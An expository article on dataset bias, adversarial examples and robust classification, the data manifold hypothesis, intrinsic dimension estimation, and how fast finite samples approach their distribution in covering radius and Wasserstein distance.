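# How well training data represent the true distribution: the data manifold, dataset bias and robust classification

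## Samples, distributions and robust classifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "panda" or "gibbon", or an e-mail "spam" or "not spam". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and a training procedure adjusts their parameters until they label a finite collection of examples well. The classifier also has to work on photographs that nobody has taken yet, so its usefulness depends on how closely the training examples resemble those photographs.

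Researchers use probability distributions to describe how well training data represent the examples a classifier will face. A distribution over inputs and labels specifies how often each kind of labelled example occurs, such as pandas in sunlight or gibbons at dusk. The *target distribution*, also called the true distribution, is the one the classifier has to work on. The *source distribution* is the one the training data came from. The two are the same if collectors draw examples at random from the target, but they differ if collectors go out only in daylight and miss the gibbons at dusk. Supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, traditionally assumes that they are the same, as Chen and Xia (2026) note in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*.

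A further assumption is that the draws are independent. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines examples as independent when they convey no information about each other. Photographs of a thousand different pandas nearly meet this condition, but a thousand frames from one video of one panda do not, so the frames provide much less information about pandas than the photographs do.

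### Training error and test error

The training error is the share of training examples that a classifier labels wrongly. Users care about the expected error over the whole target distribution, which the training error usually underestimates because training is designed to lower the training error. Nobody can compute the expected error, because the target distribution is unknown. Practitioners therefore keep some of the data out of training as a test set and report the error on it. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, likewise treats the test loss as an approximation to a quantity that cannot be computed.

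Test accuracy can be a very precise estimate. With 10,000 independent test images and a real accuracy of 95%, chance moves the measured accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. But it estimates accuracy only on the distribution the test images came from. If a collection has no photographs taken at dusk, a test set split off from it has none either, so the test score can't reveal that a classifier fails at dusk.

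Even when the source and target distributions are identical, some error is not due to a shortage of data. Liu separates the generalisation error, which is how much more the trained classifier errs than the best one in its family, from the approximation error, which is how much more that best member errs than the best possible classifier. If the best possible classifier errs on 2% of inputs, the best network of the chosen design on 3%, and the trained network on 7%, more data can reduce the trained network's error by at most four percentage points.

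A generative model approximates the distribution in another way. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines deep generative models as neural networks that learn a probability distribution over data such as images or text, so that they can produce new examples resembling the data set. Training fits the model to a finite sample by minimising a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. The generated images are new, but the model still approximates the distribution that the training data came from.

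### Small deliberate changes

A classifier can do very well on a test set and still fail on inputs that look identical to the test images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph that a network labels "panda" but relabels "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. The changed photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gets it wrong.

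The picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. Their method needs a single step. It computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), and then shifts every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

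$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and θ represents the network's parameters. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. With ε = 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and 150,000 pixel values, the change is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, easily enough to change the classifier's decision. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, so a network can withstand it and still be vulnerable to the attack. The noise's contributions mostly cancel, and if all the weights have size m, the typical change is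 εm√n, or about 0.03.

Accuracy is therefore measured in two ways. *Standard accuracy*, or clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under the worst allowed change. A change is usually allowed if it changes no pixel's value by more than a fixed ε. The panda photograph counts toward standard accuracy but not robust accuracy.

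A network's standard accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy under attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it reached 99.2% standard accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

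Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may find a harmful change that a weaker one missed. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

### Adversarial training

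That CIFAR-10 network had already gone through the main defence, *adversarial training*, which means training on worst-case changed inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The trainer can't compute the expectation over the true distribution, so it uses the training images instead. For each image, the procedure picks a random starting point within the allowed changes and takes several steps that raise the loss, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. On CIFAR-10 the researchers used seven steps of size 2 and a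 limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The procedure must repeat the attack each time it reuses an image, because the network has changed since the last time.

Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean digits and digits altered by their one-step method, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. But they measured the improvement with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the allowed change (ε) was large, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step changes and had no robustness against the multi-step attack. They also found that a network that was too small gave every image the same label when trained against the multi-step attack.

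Robust classifiers have so far had lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Results have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model had 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% standard accuracy. That gap reflects differences in network design as well as training. For the 41 robust models with a known score for the same design under ordinary training, standard accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower than that score.

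### Changes of population

A classifier can also be robust to *distribution shift*, meaning that it keeps working when the population of inputs changes, as it might with a different camera, hospital or season. The change need not be intentional, and individual inputs may look quite unlike anything in the training set. Serban and colleagues use "robustness" for both this and resistance to adversarial examples, which they describe as small, intentional drifts of the distribution. They also report that common techniques for reducing the harm from shifts in the inputs do not help against adversarial examples, so evidence of one kind of robustness is weak evidence of the other.

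Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs change but their labels do not, as when the test photographs are darker than the training ones. Under *concept shift*, the same inputs get different labels, as when doctors revise the definition of a disease and old scans get new diagnoses. Chen and Xia point out that the two are harder to separate than they look. The *support* of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Where the support of the target (test) distribution extends beyond that of the source (training) distribution, the source doesn't determine a labelling rule, so there is no definite answer to whether the rule has changed.

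Definitions of robustness also differ in what has to stay the same. Liu distinguishes between requiring the prediction to stay the same when the input changes and requiring it to match the true label of the original input. A classifier that labels every input "panda" is perfectly robust in the first sense but useless. Robust accuracy, as defined above, requires the correct label and assumes that the allowed changes are too small to alter the input's true class.

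### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is a common measure of the distance between two distributions, and it can be used to measure how far a sample lies from a distribution. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

In this example, photographs are sorted by brightness into three bins, with dark at position 0, medium at 1 and bright at 2. The target and source distributions are as follows.

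| | Dark (0) | Medium (1) | Bright (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Source | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The collectors sampled dark scenes at a fifth of the rate of bright ones (such rates form a biasing function, covered in the discussion of dataset bias). Moving 0.2 of the mass from bright to dark, a distance of 2, turns the source into the target. The work is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and no other plan takes less.

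For distributions on a line, adding up the gaps between the running totals is a shortcut to the same result, as Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. The source's running totals are 0.1 and 0.5 and the target's are 0.3 and 0.7, so the two gaps of 0.2 again give 0.4.

The measure takes account of how far apart the bins are. If the surplus of 0.2 in the bright bin had come from the medium bin, the bars would have differed by the same total, but the distance would have been 0.2, because the mass would have moved only one step. The measure also depends on the distance chosen between individual inputs. This choice is easy for brightness but not for whole images, because a photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels can look nearly the same to a viewer and still be far from the original when compared pixel by pixel.

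### Sampling error and bias

Peyré also proves that the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Applied to a sample, its source and the target, with W for the distance, this gives

$$W(\text{sample}, \text{target}) \;\le\; W(\text{sample}, \text{source}) + W(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

The distance from sample to source is the *sampling error*, which shrinks towards zero as the number of independent examples grows. The distance from source to target is the *bias*, and collecting more data of the same kind does not change it.

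Suppose the collectors draw ten photographs from the source above and get one dark, three medium and six bright. That sample lies 0.1 from the source and 0.5 from the target, which is the sum of the 0.1 sampling error and the 0.4 between source and target. A draw of two dark, three medium and five bright also lies 0.1 from the source but only 0.3 from the target, because the sampling error partly offsets the bias. Sampling error shrinks on average as the sample grows. For these three bins, a bound that Peyré uses for distributions on a line limits the average error to at most 0.8/√n for n photographs.

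| Photographs | Average sampling error, at most | Bias | Average distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.400 to 0.408 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.4000 to 0.4008 |

The average distance from the target cannot drop below 0.4, because the samples scatter around the source, which is 0.4 from the target. For ten photographs drawn at random from the target, the same bound puts the average distance at no more than 0.29. On average, then, ten unbiased photographs represent the target's brightness better than a million biased ones. However, three bins on a line are a very easy case. Images have thousands of coordinates, and their sampling error can shrink far more slowly unless the data lie close to a surface of few dimensions (the manifold assumption).

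In practice, people seldom know the bias, because at best they have only a sample of the source and a sample of the target. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) applies the triangle inequality twice to show that the bias is at most the distance between the two samples plus the sampling error of each. Calculating this bound requires a sample from the target.

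The distance between two distributions matters to a classifier only insofar as it affects the classifier's errors. The same paper proves that applying a function whose output changes by at most κ per unit of input multiplies the Wasserstein distance between two distributions by at most κ. If the loss of a fixed classifier under a fixed labelling rule meets this condition, its average values on source and target differ by at most κ times the bias. With κ = 0.5 and a bias of 0.4, the average loss can rise by at most 0.2 from source to target. Chen and Xia derive a more general bound that also allows the labels to shift.

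Adversarial examples show that such a bound may be weak. If an attacker moves every input by at most ε, the new distribution is within Wasserstein distance ε of the old one, measured in the same units. The attack on the MNIST network therefore moved the distribution by at most 0.3, but it reduced accuracy by 92.8 percentage points. For a network like that, κ is large, so a distance between source and target that looks small guarantees very little.

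## The data manifold and whether real data have one

A sample of images can represent its source well only if the images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. The *manifold hypothesis* is that they do. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or a higher-dimensional counterpart, that looks flat up close. The surface of the Earth, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it. The *data manifold* is the manifold on or near which the data are hypothesized to lie.

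### Dimension, curvature and reach

The *intrinsic dimension* k of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small piece of it, and the *ambient dimension* d is the number of coordinates of the space around it. The *codimension*, d − k, is the number of directions that lead off the manifold. A circle drawn in the plane has k = 1, d = 2 and codimension 1. The same circle in a space of 1,000 dimensions still has k = 1, but its codimension is 999.

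*Curvature* measures how fast a manifold bends away from its *tangent space*, the flat space that touches it at a point. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines the curvature of a curve at a point as one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. A circle of radius r therefore has curvature 1/r everywhere.

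The *reach* τ is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. The centre of a circle is equally far from every point of the circle, and any point closer to the circle than that has only one nearest point, so the reach equals the radius. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, also give the reach as a formula over pairs of points p and q on the manifold:

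$$\tau = \inf_{p \neq q} \frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\,\mathrm{dist}(q-p,\;T_p)}$$

Here T_p is the set of tangent directions at p. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points p and q are 2 apart, and q lies 2 away from the tangent line at p, so the ratio is 4/(2 × 2) = 1. Every other pair also gives 1.

A manifold that bends gently can still have a small reach if two parts of it pass close to each other. For example, if two circles have the same centre and radii 1 and 1.2, any point at radius 1.1 is 0.1 away from each circle, so the reach of the pair is only 0.1.

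Images can form manifolds in the same sense. The dSprites collection, which Koulakis and Seibold adapted for testing geometric methods, has pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart on a grid of 64 × 64 pixels. Each shape varies in size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, so the pictures of one shape form a manifold with k = 4 in a space with d = 4,096, and the codimension is 4,092. Rotation leads back to its starting point, as on a circle, while size and the two positions have limits. The manifold for photographs of a solid object has a few more dimensions. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) counts three for the object's rotation and two for a single light source.

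Image manifolds can bend sharply. If a single white pixel moves across a black picture one position at a time, any two of the resulting pictures differ in exactly two pixels, so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart whether the pixel has moved one position or ten. Ten steps cover a length of 14.1 but end only 1.41 from the start, and the path turns by 120 degrees between steps. The path bends less for larger and blurrier shapes, because successive pictures overlap.

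### Three versions of the hypothesis

In its strictest form, the manifold hypothesis is that an input drawn from the distribution lies on one smooth k-dimensional manifold with probability one, so the number of dimensions must be the same everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) consider that unrealistic, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1. They propose a *union of manifolds* instead, made up of several separate pieces, each connected and with its own intrinsic dimension. One 2 can change continuously into another 2 without ceasing to be a digit, but a 2 changing into an 8 probably passes through shapes that are neither.

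A looser version lets the data lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, formalized this by requiring a manifold of dimension k, with volume at most V and reach at least τ, such that the average squared distance from a random input to the manifold is at most a tolerance η.

Without limits on volume and reach, every finite data set would satisfy the hypothesis with k = 1, because a curve that is long and tangled enough can pass through any finite set of points. *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) requires a minimum reach before estimating dimension for the same reason, because a one-dimensional curve can be so interwoven that it looks like a surface of two or more dimensions.

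### Where data can lie and how often

The manifold determines which inputs can occur, and a density on the manifold determines how often they do. The density is a probability per unit of length on a curve, or per unit of area on a surface, rather than per unit of ordinary volume, because curves and surfaces have no volume.

A sample can cover the manifold well but get the proportions wrong, or the reverse. Suppose the target distribution is photographs of a statue taken from all sides, which form a closed loop, with every direction equally likely. One collector takes 900 photographs evenly spaced around the front half and 100 around the back half. Every possible view is within one degree of a photograph, but the front makes up 90% of the sample when it should make up 50%. Another collector takes four photographs, 90 degrees apart. The front and back each make up half of this sample, as they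 should, but some views are 45 degrees from the nearest photograph.

The same distinction applies to biased collection. Photographing dusk at a fifth of the proper rate distorts the density but leaves the manifold intact, whereas never photographing it removes part of the manifold.

### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Most methods for estimating k use the distances between neighbouring data points. In a small, evenly filled piece of a k-dimensional manifold, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^k. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. In ten dimensions it multiplies the count by 1,024, so most of a point's neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from it.

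The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel turns this into a formula. If T_j is the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and m is the number of neighbours used, the estimate at x is

$$\hat{k}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{T_m(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

With three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the two logarithms are 0.693 and 0.223, their average is 0.458, and the estimate is 2.2. With neighbours at 0.90, 0.96 and 1.0, the estimate is 13.7. An estimate from a single point is very noisy, so users combine estimates from many points. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and that the density is constant within each neighbourhood.

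In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this estimator to standard image collections. They first checked it on images of basenji dogs generated by BigGAN, which turns 128 random numbers into an image. With all but ten of the numbers fixed at zero, the images can have at most ten intrinsic dimensions, and the estimates settled around ten. For real photographs from ImageNet, with 150,528 pixel values each, the estimates were between 26 and 43, depending on the number of neighbours. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they were between 7 and 13.

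Later work suggests that these figures are too low. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) replaced neighbour distances with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. For an image slightly off the manifold, the direction in which probability rises fastest points almost straight back to the manifold, and the trained model approximates this direction. The researchers made many slightly noisy copies of an image and recorded the direction for each. The number of independent directions among them is the codimension, and subtracting it from d gives k. On MNIST, the estimates of k ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9.

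Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, returned to estimating dimension from neighbouring points, but used the angles between them as well as the distances. They compared the distances and angles with those in simulated data of known dimension, which partly corrects for the shortage of data. The table gives the range of their estimates over two classes per collection and four variants of the method.

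| Collection | Pope and colleagues, whole collection | Huang and colleagues, single classes | Stanczuk and colleagues, single classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7–13 | 14–20 | 66–152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 | 16–34 | not estimated |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 21–59 | not estimated |

Neighbour-based estimates tend to come out low when the data have many dimensions, because even the nearest of several thousand points is far away and the "small neighbourhood" in the formula covers a good part of the manifold. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with BigGAN, images of golden retrievers made from 120 freely varying numbers got an estimate of 22, which shows the same tendency. The successful check at ten dimensions is therefore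 weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for data with a hundred.

The diffusion method did better on known shapes, with estimates of 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions. On natural images, however, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* that their own diffusion-based estimates varied with the network's design, and they recommend using the estimates to rank images by complexity. Preprocessing can matter just as much. When Huang and colleagues gave ImageNet's koala photographs equal brightness and contrast, the estimates from two variants of their method rose from 25 and 45 to 72 and 70. Equalising the images should remove a couple of dimensions at most, so the rise has to come from the estimator.

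So nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of MNIST to within a factor of ten. Even the highest estimate, 152, is well below the 784 pixels in each image, but data whose dimension is a fifth of the pixel count are much less low-dimensional than data whose dimension is a sixtieth of it.

### Evidence for and against

A common argument for the hypothesis is that random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. This shows that real images fill a tiny part of the space, but not that they have few dimensions. A ball of radius 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions has 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball of radius 1, but it still has all 1,000 dimensions. Each image also has close neighbours that can be reached by small changes in contrast or brightness. This observation fits a manifold better, but it sets no upper limit on k.

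The evidence is more direct for very small pieces of images. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of many 3 × 3 pixel patches, each a point in nine dimensions. The study found that the patches lie close to a two-dimensional surface called a Klein bottle.

Fefferman and colleagues also proved that a test of the general hypothesis exists. From independent samples, their algorithm establishes one of two things: either some manifold with roughly the stated volume and reach fits the data to roughly the stated tolerance, or no manifold meets somewhat stricter limits. Between the two lies a zone where both are true and either answer is correct. The number of samples depends on k, V, τ and η, and not on the ambient dimension at all. It is of the order of

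$$n \approx \frac{N\,\ln^4(N/\eta) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}, \qquad N = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{k}} + \frac{1}{(\eta\tau)^{k/2}}\right)$$

where δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer.

The test is impractical even for a curve. With k = 1, V = 6.28 (the length of a circle of radius 1), τ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and the unknown constants set to 1, N is about 101 and n is about seven billion, and the number of arithmetic operations is exponential in n. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the unknown constants make the test impossible to use. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that a large ambient dimension is not an obstacle in itself.

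Brown and colleagues looked for evidence that image collections fall into separate pieces. Many generators turn random noise into images by a continuous function. Such a function can't map one connected set of noise onto several disconnected sets of images, so a single generator must produce some images in the gaps. If the gaps are real, training a separate generator for each class should help, even with the same total computation. On MNIST, this improved the FID score, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 19.1 to 13.5 (lower is better). Splitting the digits at random worsened the score to 23.7, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the random split did at least as well as the split by class. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues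 attribute to too few images per class.

They also found that neighbour-based dimension estimates differed widely between classes in every collection except SVHN. These estimates are known to be biased, so their absolute values are doubtful, but diffusion-based estimates for MNIST also differ by more than a factor of two between digits. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence against a single manifold of constant dimension. The evidence that the pieces are truly disconnected is weaker, and Brown and colleagues allow that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may belong to one piece. Their version of the hypothesis also doesn't cover a dimension that varies within a piece.

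Image generation provides some indirect evidence that real images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares training a network to predict the clean image with training it to predict a quantity that contains noise. Both worked when each image patch had 48 values. With 768 values per patch, as many as the width of the network's internal layers, only predicting the clean image worked. Noise spreads in all 768 directions, so this result would be expected if clean images did not, but also if clean images were predictable for some other reason.

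The most direct counterevidence comes from language models. These models split text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Robinson and colleagues counted how many other tokens lie within radius r of a given token and plotted the count against r, both on logarithmic scales. On a manifold, the slope equals the dimension and should stay constant for radii below the reach. They also tested a less restrictive model, a *fibre bundle*, in which the slope may fall as r grows but may not rise. For example, a cable is three-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional line from afar.

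| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the manifold test fails | Failures of the fibre-bundle test (small + large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 + 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 + 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 + 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 + 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, but a single genuine failure is enough to refute the strict hypothesis, and passing the test does not prove that a manifold exists. The estimated dimension also varies widely from token to token. In GPT2, at small radii, it is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

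The result has two limitations. A failed test can mean a true irregularity, such as a sharp point or a pinch, or only that the manifold has a smaller reach than Robinson and colleagues assumed. The embeddings are also fixed tables produced by training, not samples of text or images. The finding refutes the assumption for these four tables and makes it unsafe to take for granted elsewhere, but it isn't evidence about photographs.

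### If the hypothesis holds only roughly

The strict version is false for stored photographs, because an image file rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical rounding error is about 0.0011, and over 150,528 values these errors add up to a straight-line distance of 0.0011 × √150,528 ≈ 0.44. Nobody can see this change, but it moves the image almost entirely in directions off the manifold.

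Whether this matters depends on the manifold's reach. If the reach is larger than the displacement, each stored image still has one nearest point on the manifold, so a change to the image can be split into a part along the manifold and a part leading off it. If the reach is smaller, that split can fail. The reach is zero if two branches of the manifold cross, as in a figure of eight. Any guarantee that requires a minimum reach then doesn't apply to the manifold as a whole, although it may still apply to pieces away from the crossing.

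The intrinsic dimension is also no longer a single number. At distances shorter than the noise, the data spread in all d directions, and the low dimension appears only at longer distances. Noise most affects estimators that rely on the nearest neighbour. When Huang and colleagues added noise of 40% of the typical neighbour spacing to 24 manifolds of known dimension, the average error of their first-neighbour method rose from 7% to 28%, while that of a version using the fifth and tenth neighbours rose from 9% to 18%. If the data form a union, each piece has its own k, and the dimension of the whole is usually defined as the highest of these, even if examples rarely come from that piece.

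The link between low intrinsic dimension and easy learning seems better supported. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell artificial basenjis from artificial beagles, using images generated from 16, 32, 64 or 128 freely varying numbers. The networks needed more examples to reach the same test error when the images had more intrinsic dimensions, but enlarging the images, which raises only d, made little or no difference. In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026), diffusion models likewise learned images with 10 intrinsic dimensions much better than images with 100, and the gap widened slightly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

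Those images came from a generator, so their dimension was low by construction. Real collections have no such guarantee, but Pope and colleagues found that the number of examples needed still mostly followed the estimated dimension, with some exceptions when the training set was small. An approximate manifold is apparently enough for this relationship to hold. Robustness depends on more of the geometry. An attacker can push an input in any of the d − k directions that lead off the manifold, so the distance between the branches of different classes matters as much as the dimension.

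## How closely a finite sample approximates the distribution

Even if collection is unbiased, so that the n examples are independent draws from the target distribution, the sample differs from the distribution because it consists of n separate points, while the distribution is spread over a continuous surface. The size of the difference depends on n, the intrinsic dimension k, and how the difference is measured.

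### Three measures of closeness

The *covering radius* h is the greatest distance from any point of the manifold M to its nearest example:

$$h = \sup_{y \in M}\; \min_{1 \le i \le n} \|y - x_i\|$$

Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, describe the covering radius as the radius of the largest neighbourhood that contains no example, where the neighbourhood is centred on a point of the set the examples are drawn from, so one badly covered spot is enough to make it large.

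The *Hausdorff distance* compares two sets, such as the true manifold M and an estimate M̂ that someone has fitted to the sample. It is the greatest distance from any point of either set to the other set:

$$H(M,\hat M) = \max\left\{\sup_{a \in M} \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat M),\; \sup_{b \in \hat M} \mathrm{dist}(b,M)\right\}$$

The Hausdorff distance has to be measured both from the manifold to the estimate and from the estimate to the manifold, because an estimate can leave out part of the manifold or add a part that doesn't exist. If the estimate is the sample itself, this distance equals the covering radius.

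The Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution depends on proportions as well as positions. Because the distance is an average, a small region that the sample misses barely affects it.

The two collections of statue photographs described earlier show how much the three measures can differ. We can treat the possible views as points on a circle of radius 1. A simple estimate of the manifold then joins neighbouring photographed views with straight lines. The covering radius and the Wasserstein distance in the table are measured along the circle.

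| | 900 front views, 100 back views | 4 views |
|---|---|---|
| Covering radius | 0.016 | 0.79 |
| Hausdorff distance of the straight-line estimate | 0.0001 | 0.29 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The thousand views locate the circle far better than the four do, but they are further from the distribution in Wasserstein distance, because 40% of their mass has to move from the front to the back. The Hausdorff distance also depends on how the circle is estimated. Someone who knew the views form a circle could fit one exactly through the four points, which would make the Hausdorff distance zero while the covering radius stayed at 0.79.

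The covering radius and the Wasserstein distance can disagree however large the sample grows. In an example from Reznikov and Saff, the distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, but the set to be covered also includes the isolated point 2, which has probability zero. No sample contains that point, so the covering radius is at least 1 for every n, while the Wasserstein distance goes to zero. If the point has positive probability, the covering radius eventually shrinks. If that probability is 0.001, a sample of 1,000 misses the point 37% of the time. The covering radius is then at least 1, but the miss adds only about 0.001 to the Wasserstein distance.

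### How the covering radius shrinks

For random examples with a roughly even density, the covering radius falls in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/k), where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, divide a manifold of volume V into cells of width r. There are about V/r^k cells, and a random example lands in a given one with probability of about r^k/V. All n examples miss that cell with probability

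$$\left(1 - \frac{r^k}{V}\right)^n \approx e^{-n r^k / V}$$

Some cell probably remains empty until the probability that a given cell is empty falls below one divided by the number of cells. That happens when nr^k/V is about log n, which gives r ≈ (V log n / n)^(1/k).

Placing the examples better would help only a little. Balls of radius h around the n examples have to cover the k-dimensional manifold, so h can't fall faster than n^(−1/k). *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016) notes that well-chosen points reach this rate, while random points have a radius larger by a factor of (log n)^(1/k). For a million examples, that factor is 3.7 in two dimensions and 1.3 in ten.

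Reznikov and Saff found the exact limit for smooth closed manifolds with an even density:

$$h \approx \left(\frac{V}{v_k}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here v_k is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. The table gives the formula's values for spheres of radius 1. Because the formula is a limit, these values are approximate for a finite n. The last column omits the logarithm.

| Dimension k | h for 1,000 examples | h for 1 million | h for 1 billion | Data needed to halve h |
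|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.00004 | 0.00000007 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1,024 times |

The logarithm slightly raises the number of examples needed. On the two-dimensional sphere, halving the covering radius of 1,000 examples takes about 4,900 examples rather than 4,000. In ten dimensions, going from a million examples to a billion doesn't quite halve the radius.

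Pope and colleagues' estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension ranged from 26 to 43, and were probably too low. Halving the covering radius would take 67 million times as many images in 26 dimensions and nine trillion times as many in 43, which is more than anyone could collect.

The holes contain little probability. Reznikov and Saff also show that, under similar conditions, a random sample of n points very probably has a point in every ball whose probability is more than a constant times log n / n, whatever the dimension. But a ball with little probability can still be wide. In ten dimensions, halving a ball's radius removes 99.9% of its volume, so a ball with a thousandth of the probability is half as wide as one that contains nearly everything.

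An uneven density makes the covering radius larger, even in an unbiased sample, because the most sparsely sampled region determines the radius. If 1% of a target distribution is spread over a tenth of its manifold, that tenth has a tenth of the average density, and covering it to the same radius takes about ten times as much data as it would if the density were uniform.

### Wasserstein rates

Dudley proved in 1968 that, for a distribution with a density that fills d dimensions, the average Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and the distribution falls as n^(−1/d) when d is greater than 2. If d were the number of pixel values in an image, no feasible amount of data would noticeably reduce this distance. Weed and Bach (2017) proved in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the rate depends instead on the distribution's intrinsic dimension.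 On a compact k-dimensional manifold with k greater than 2, the rate is essentially n^(−1/k).

Their proof compares the sample and the distribution on coarser and finer grids. Suppose a grid divides the manifold into m cells of width w. By chance, the sample's share of each cell is a little off, and these errors add up to at most about √(m/n). Correcting them means moving that much mass over a distance of about w. Since m is about w^(−k), the cost at this scale is

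$$w \cdot \sqrt{\frac{w^{-k}}{n}} = \frac{w^{\,1-k/2}}{\sqrt n}$$

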